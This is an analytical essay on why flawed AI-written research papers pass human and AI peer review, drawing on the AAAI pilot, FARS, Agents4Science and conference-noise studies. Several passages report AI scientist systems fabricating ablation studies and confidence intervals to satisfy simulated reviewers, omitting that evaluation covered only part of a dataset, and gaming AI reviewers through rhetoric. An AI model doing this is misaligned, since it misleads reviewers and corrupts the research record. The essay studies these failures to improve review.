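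Even a rater with no such bias can credit a review only for the faults it lists. Suppose one reviewer makes 15 sensible suggestions but misses that the test data were also in the training data, and another writes two sentences pointing out the overlap. Most readers would rate the longer review higher if they saw each review without the other. If both reviewers miss the problem, the rater probably will too, and won't mark either review down for it.

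This also limits what one can conclude from the AAAI pilot, the largest trial of AI reviews so far. In 2025, Biswas and colleagues' system wrote one clearly labelled AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review for the AAAI-26 conference, in addition to the human reviews. It finished all the reviews in less than a day and cost less than $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

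The team then surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior researchers in charge and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest difference was in identifying technical errors, where the AI reviews averaged 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves.

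The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews were AI-written. Many did not think AI reviews could replace human ones. Among reviewers and senior researchers, 46.6% agreed the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% agreed it had overlooked something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

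The pilot's survey ratings favour the multi-stage system over human reviewers, and its planted-error test favours the system over a language model given a single prompt. Biswas and colleagues did not ask people to review the papers with planted errors, so the study can't show whether the system finds more faults than a human reviewer.

### Faults that lie outside the manuscript

In all these tests, the researchers planted the errors in the manuscript. This method can test whether reviewers catch contradictions, wrong formulas and misreported sources, which an attentive reader can find in the paper itself or in the literature. The most serious faults of many AI-written papers are beyond its reach, because the manuscript describes an experiment that the code never ran. Luo and colleagues' AI auditor was right 53.7% of the time with only the manuscript and 81.5% with the code and logs.

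A planted error may also be easier to find than a result an AI system invented. When a researcher changes one number in a finished paper, the rest of the paper often still matches the old number. An AI scientist system writes the whole manuscript, so it can make an invented result consistent with the rest of the paper. For example, the confidence intervals that Jr. AI Scientist invented were consistent with its main results table.

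Fully fabricated papers are a closer match for this problem. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment called BadScientist, in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated submissions, depending on the strategy used to deceive them. This figure does not predict how often an ordinary AI-written paper with invented results would pass, because these papers were designed to deceive reviewers and no conference accepted them.

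Planted-error tests also can't show how common each fault is in real papers. Litvak spread the errors evenly across categories because nobody knows the natural distribution, and Zubeldia and colleagues left out inadequate experiments and missing controls because there is often no agreed answer. The mix of faults matters a great deal for AI-written papers. If a paper has five faults visible in the manuscript and five conflicts with the code, a reviewer who finds 80% of the visible faults and none of the conflicts finds 40% overall.

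A better test for AI-written papers would be to plant conflicts between the manuscript and its accompanying files, then give reviewers both. Luo and colleagues tested an AI auditor in a similar way by altering the code and logs of some projects. Nobody seems to have tried this with human reviewers.

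## What the cases share, and why flawed papers pass

Reviewers of AI-written papers often pointed out weak designs and missing experiments but rarely noticed when a paper did not match its code or data. The table shows what four groups of readers found in the AI-written papers described so far. The conference reviewers include the human experts at Agents4Science, and the auditors include FARS's volunteers, who had the code and logs.

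| Kind of fault | Workshop and conference reviewers | AI reviewers | Outside experts with only the manuscript | Auditors with the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal contradiction | Mentioned none in the published reviews of the AI Scientist-v2 paper | Caught several at Agents4Science | Complained that figures did not match the text | Found several, but missed one that an AI reviewer had caught |
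| Design fault | Named some, usually as points to improve | Named many, but one called a weak paper "technically flawless" | Named some and considered one fatal | FARS's volunteers named many, but Sakana AI's team was lenient |
| Conflict with the outside record | Missed a misattributed reference | Missed irrelevant citations, and one took a real model for an invented one | Complained of odd citations | Found misattributed, irrelevant and invented references |
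| Conflict with the artifacts | Noticed one symptom, a correction with no clear effect | Questioned 13.8% of the affected claims at Agents4Science | Doubted one speed-up, which the code then helped to explain | Found some in every set of papers |
| Omission | Asked for missing experiments and analyses | Asked for error bars and more comparisons | Complained of missing references | Found undisclosed changes to the data |

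The readers saw different papers, so the table can't show which group is best overall. The cases differ most on internal contradictions. AI reviewers at Agents4Science noticed two different values for the same statistic, but the published workshop reviews don't mention that the text reports 84% accuracy while the plot stops at 40%. Jr. AI Scientist's conference reviewers, also AI systems, did not object to claims the figures didn't support, though they read earlier versions of the papers.

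Readers also disagreed about how much a fault mattered. A workshop reviewer and an outside blogger both questioned the reasoning behind the AI Scientist-v2 paper's penalty, but one gave the paper a 7 and the other a 2.

Having the files did not guarantee a better reading. Sakana AI's team probably undercounted the train-test overlap, and FARS's volunteers often disagreed about whether the same paper contained a violation. The only finding the cases share is that readers without the files almost never identified conflicts between a paper and its artifacts.

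### Trust in the reported procedure

Reviewers normally assume that somebody ran an experiment the way the manuscript describes it, and then judge whether the experiment was good and whether the conclusions follow. This would explain why AI reviewers at Agents4Science did worst on conflicts over experimental procedure.

Many of the resulting numbers look ordinary. In one run that Luo and colleagues examined, Agent Laboratory reported 71.0% accuracy, which looks like a believable improvement on the previous best of 70%. But the system had tested its method on only part of the dataset and did not mention this in the paper.

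Human authors make such mistakes too. Kim and colleagues used papers from *Nature* and related journals to compare reviewers. One paper described 1,000 random repetitions of a test on brain data, but an AI reviewer opened the code and found 68 fixed splits of the data, one for each brain region. The reviewer also found that the paper gave the number of predictors as nine but listed only seven, which a reader without the code could have caught by counting.

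Trust convincingly explains why reviewers missed conflicts with the artifacts, but not why they missed most other faults. It can't explain missed faults that were visible in the manuscript. The workshop reviewers could have compared a caption with its graph without distrusting anyone. At FARS, the review form explicitly withdrew the usual assumption of good faith, but that did not solve the problem.

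### Good prose as a sign of care

Writing well used to take time and a good understanding of the subject, so a well-written paper was some evidence of careful research. Language models have made good prose easy to produce, and reviewers who still read it as a sign of care will be too generous.

Suppose that half of all papers are careful and half careless, and that 80% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones are polished. Out of 100 papers, 40 careful and 10 careless ones are polished, so a polished paper has an 80% chance of being careful. Now suppose language models raise those rates to 95% for careful papers and 90% for careless ones. On average, 47.5 careful and 45 careless papers are then polished, and a polished paper's chance of being careful falls to about 51%. A reviewer who hasn't adjusted would expect one polished paper in five to be careless, when almost half are. Clumsy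 prose would still count against a paper, since only a third of clumsy papers would be careful, but just 7.5% of papers would be clumsy.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for such a change in 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024. They identified probable AI help from the wording of abstracts and measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. They used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for quality. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with such signs. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 followed the same pattern.

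The study by Kusumegi and colleagues supports the idea that complex prose is no longer a useful sign of quality, but it doesn't show that reviewers are misled by such prose. The study measured quality by the reviewers' verdicts, which were worse for AI-assisted papers with more complex prose. Reviewers may still have been too generous to these papers, but finding out would require a measure of quality independent of peer review. Complexity is also not the same as good writing, and the study doesn't establish cause and effect.

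### Does wording alone change scores?

Experiments can answer this more directly by giving reviewers different versions of the same research. For *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) had professional editors improve 30 papers by economics doctoral students, spending about six hours on each. Thirty economists then each judged five original and five edited papers, without knowing about the editing or seeing both versions of any paper. They rated the edited versions 0.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference.

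This is good evidence that better writing raises scores, but the economists typically spent less than five minutes on a paper, which is closer to a quick screening than a full review. Some of the increase may be deserved, because a clear argument is easier to judge than a confused one. Feld and colleagues did not test whether better writing makes a serious fault harder to notice. Their editors also made the papers simpler to read, whereas Kusumegi and colleagues studied complex writing, so the two studies measure different kinds of polish.

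AI reviewers seem to respond more to confidence than to fluency. In *Style over Substance?*, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 submissions in different styles while keeping the scientific content the same. Six AI reviewers then scored each version separately. Whether the English read like a native speaker's made little difference to the scores, but all six reviewers scored the confident version above the cautious one more often than the reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most one-sided, scoring the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the cautious version higher for 6%, with ties for the rest.

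The cautious versions were hedged unusually heavily, with about nine times as many hedging expressions per thousand words as the originals. All six AI reviewers scored them lower than the originals, while only two scored the confident versions significantly higher. The experiment therefore shows mainly that AI reviewers penalise caution. An AI scientist system that honestly qualified its claims could receive lower scores for doing so.

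*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 120 papers. Changing how a paper presented its evidence and novelty shifted AI reviewers' scores by up to about a third of a point on average, while more sophisticated vocabulary and syntax made almost no difference. The model that rewrote the papers could also change captions and tables, so the study did not test wording alone.

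The best evidence that experienced reviewers mistake length for substance comes from a randomised trial in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023). The researchers padded ten reviews, raising their average length from 268 to 755 words, and 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers rated the reviews with the papers at hand. The padded versions averaged 4.29 out of 7 and the originals 3.73. The trial tested reviews rather than papers, so it can't show whether people judge long papers in the same way.

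Fluency seems to have only a minor influence on how people review AI-written papers. FARS's volunteers gave presentation scores that were less closely related to their overall ratings than their scores for soundness or contribution were. And the AI Scientist-v2 paper was not particularly polished, since several of its captions contradicted their figures.

### Drafts revised for simulated reviewers

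Many AI scientist systems revise their papers in response to a simulated reviewer. Slides assembled by Khuong and colleagues show that The AI Scientist-v2 also used an image-reading model to comment on its plots. If a system keeps the revisions that satisfy its critics, it will tend to remove the faults those critics can detect and leave the others. Conference reviewers then receive a paper already revised to address many of the objections they would normally raise.

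This is harmful when the system can satisfy a critic without doing the work, as when Jr. AI Scientist fabricated ablation studies that a simulated reviewer had requested. Human reviewers value ablation studies too. In the reviews that Tang and colleagues collected, 25.2% praised thorough ablations and 31.9% complained that some were missing. A fabricated ablation study could therefore improve a paper's chances with both human and AI reviewers.

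But feedback from an AI reviewer may not be what raises the scores. Li and colleagues gave some rewriting models a review before the final revision and had others revise the paper again without one. The review did not consistently raise scores, and the gains shrank after the second revision. This objection applies only to presentation, because the rewriting models had instructions to preserve the findings. Jr. AI Scientist raised its papers' scores by adding false content, which Li and colleagues' experiment excluded.

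It is also unclear how far higher scores from AI reviewers carry over to human reviewers, who rated FARS's papers much lower than the Stanford Agentic Reviewer did. Revising a paper for a simulated reviewer is a proven cause of some fabricated results, but nobody has shown that it makes human reviewers more likely to accept a flawed paper.

### The best of many runs

Sakana AI's team chose three manuscripts from a much larger output, and Jr. AI Scientist's developers went through about ten ideas for each one that worked. This selection improves the papers that reviewers see but not the system itself.

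FARS gives some idea of how much selection matters, because Analemma published every paper the system completed. Only two of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers reached an average of 6, the threshold for acceptance. Three of these papers chosen at random would have about a 6% chance (1 − (93/95)³) of including at least one that reached the threshold. Sakana AI's team reported one success in three submissions, which would be surprising without selection. The comparison is rough, since FARS is a different system and its reviewers applied a conference scale.

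Selection can also make faults harder to find. Suppose a system writes 100 papers, half with an obvious contradiction and, independently, half with a fault in the code. If people read the manuscripts and discard the contradictory ones, about 50 papers remain, and about 25 of those still have a fault in the code. The reviewers see cleaner papers, but the experiments behind them are no better.

However, selection explains why a presentable paper reached the reviewers, but not why they overlooked its remaining faults. The people who chose the AI Scientist-v2 manuscripts did not remove even the obvious contradictions, and reviewers scored two of the three below the threshold. FARS's papers did not go through such selection, yet two reviewers gave a 6 to a paper with a control experiment that could not test what it was meant to. Selection is therefore a strong reason not to judge a system's typical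 work by one accepted paper, but a weaker explanation of what reviewers miss.

### Busy and uncertain reviewers

Idle Words blames the workshop's decision partly on low standards, but mostly on overloaded reviewers who do little more than approve papers. ICLR 2026 had 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews, according to figures that Liu and colleagues cite.

Some direct evidence suggests that hurried reviewers are more generous. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, found signs that reviews submitted after the deadline for NeurIPS 2014 were shorter and less confident and gave higher scores. FARS's volunteers were also less confident when they liked a paper, averaging 4.30 out of 5 for papers they gave a 0 and 3.46 for papers they gave a 6. Unsure reviewers may give authors the benefit of the doubt, but finding a clear fault would also make a reviewer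 both harsher and more confident.

Liu and colleagues' model of reviewers' incentives also shows how overload could sustain itself. In the model, *x* is the share of authors who write mainly to get accepted, and γ + κ*x* is a reviewer's gain from judging superficially instead of carefully. With the invented values γ = −1 and κ = 4, reviewers gain from judging superficially once more than a quarter of authors write this way. Superficial reviewing can in turn make writing for acceptance more attractive. If both effects are strong enough, a field can settle into either careful or superficial reviewing, depending on where it starts. The model shows that a field could get stuck in superficial reviewing, but its numerical examples don't come from measurements of real reviewers.

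The growth in submissions has not clearly increased each reviewer's workload. In 2021, NeurIPS had 9,122 submissions, more than 8,000 reviewers and 708 area chairs. In 2025, it had 21,575 submissions, 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs. Each area chair handled about 13 papers in both years, and with three reviews per paper, the average reviewer wrote slightly more than three. The newer reviewers may have less experience, and many people review for several conferences, so reviewing may still have become harder.

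AI reviewers give another reason to doubt that time pressure fully explains why flawed papers pass. They don't get tired, and at Agents4Science they always reported full confidence, yet they questioned few of the claims that conflicted with the code. Time pressure probably explains why people overlook contradictions and invented references, but it explains little about why they miss faults that can't be found by reading the paper.

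### Workshops and negative results

A workshop may knowingly accept a paper with weak evidence because the organisers want to discuss early work. The AI Scientist-v2 paper suited its workshop particularly well, since it reported an idea that had failed.

Negative results also make coding mistakes harder to notice. Reviewers look for an error when a new method appears to double the accuracy, but they are less suspicious when a method makes no difference, even though a coding mistake can easily produce that result. The AI Scientist-v2 applied its penalty to the wrong part of the network and found no benefit, so the result is weak evidence about whether the intended penalty would have worked. Reviewers need evidence that the code did what the paper describes before they can interpret a negative result.

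Scores from an AI reviewer suggest that the workshop was lenient. Tang and colleagues used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which applies standards similar to ICLR's, to score three papers by The AI Scientist-v2, probably the three workshop manuscripts. The papers averaged 2.40 out of 10, while the nine workshop reviews averaged 4.67. An AI reviewer may be stricter than people, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the venue alone. However, the same AI reviewer gave FARS's papers higher scores than people did.

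More selective venues have also accepted flawed papers. Agents4Science accepted papers that conflicted with their code, and the main NeurIPS conference accepted papers with false references. The workshop's reviewers, however, scored the other two AI Scientist-v2 manuscripts below its threshold. A workshop's low bar helps explain why reviewers tolerate weak ideas, but reviewers can miss faults without it.

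### Is review simply noisy?

Peer review is also inconsistent for papers written by people, so the acceptance of a flawed AI-written paper may need no special explanation. NeurIPS has twice measured this inconsistency by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two complete decisions or withdrawn after review | 166 | 882 |
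| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Expected share if both committees had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | 50.6% |

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the 2021 NeurIPS results and the random baselines. If two committees each accept a random 22.7% of papers, they will disagree about 35.1% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The real committees disagreed less than this, but still about many papers. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates how inconsistent ICLR decisions are by simulating second committees instead of using duplicate reviews. With three reviewers per paper, its simulation closely matched the disagreement measured at NeurIPS in 2021.

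Inconsistent scoring can let a weak paper through. After correcting for some reviewers' general strictness or leniency, Cortes and Lawrence found that about half of the remaining variation in the 2014 scores was shared by reviewers of the same paper and about half reflected individual opinion. The individual half had a variance of 1.27 on a ten-point scale, so the average of three reviews varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(1.27/3), or about 0.65 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a paper that deserves to be one point below the threshold would still average above it about 6% of the time, which could mean many weak papers at a large conference.

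Tang and colleagues consider the disagreement among FARS's reviewers similar to that at leading conferences. Of the papers with at least two reviews, 28.4% received the same rating from every reviewer, and another 47.4% received ratings that spanned only two adjacent levels.

The NeurIPS experiments mostly measured disagreement about merit, not about faults. In 2021, the organisers accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless it had a fatal flaw. They rejected only four papers for that reason, and in two other cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. At most six of the 203 split decisions, or about 3%, therefore seem to have depended on a fatal flaw. If both committees overlooked the same flaw, their decisions would have counted as consistent. Cortes and Lawrence make a similar point with an invented example, in which two committees agree perfectly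 because both choose papers by the number of references.

Having a second committee review the same papers could show whether flawed papers pass by chance or because fluent writing misleads reviewers. The second committee would often reject a flawed paper that had passed by chance, but would tend to repeat a mistake caused by fluent writing. Both committees would also accept a paper if its fault was impossible to see in the manuscript, so the test would need to use papers with faults that an attentive reader could find.

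A conference could take several papers, prepare a plain and a polished version of each, plant the same visible fault in both, and assign reviewers to the versions at random. If review is merely noisy, the two versions will receive the same average score and reviewers will name the fault equally often. If polish only makes papers more pleasant to read, the polished versions will score higher, but reviewers will name the fault just as often. If reviewers name the fault less often in the polished versions, that would be the clearest sign that fluency hides faults.

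An experiment would need about 150 reviews of the plain versions and 150 of the polished ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 points, if scores vary as much as Cortes and Lawrence measured. Finding a fall in the detection rate from 30% to 20% would take about 290 of each. Either experiment would need only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of reviews that a leading conference now collects every year.
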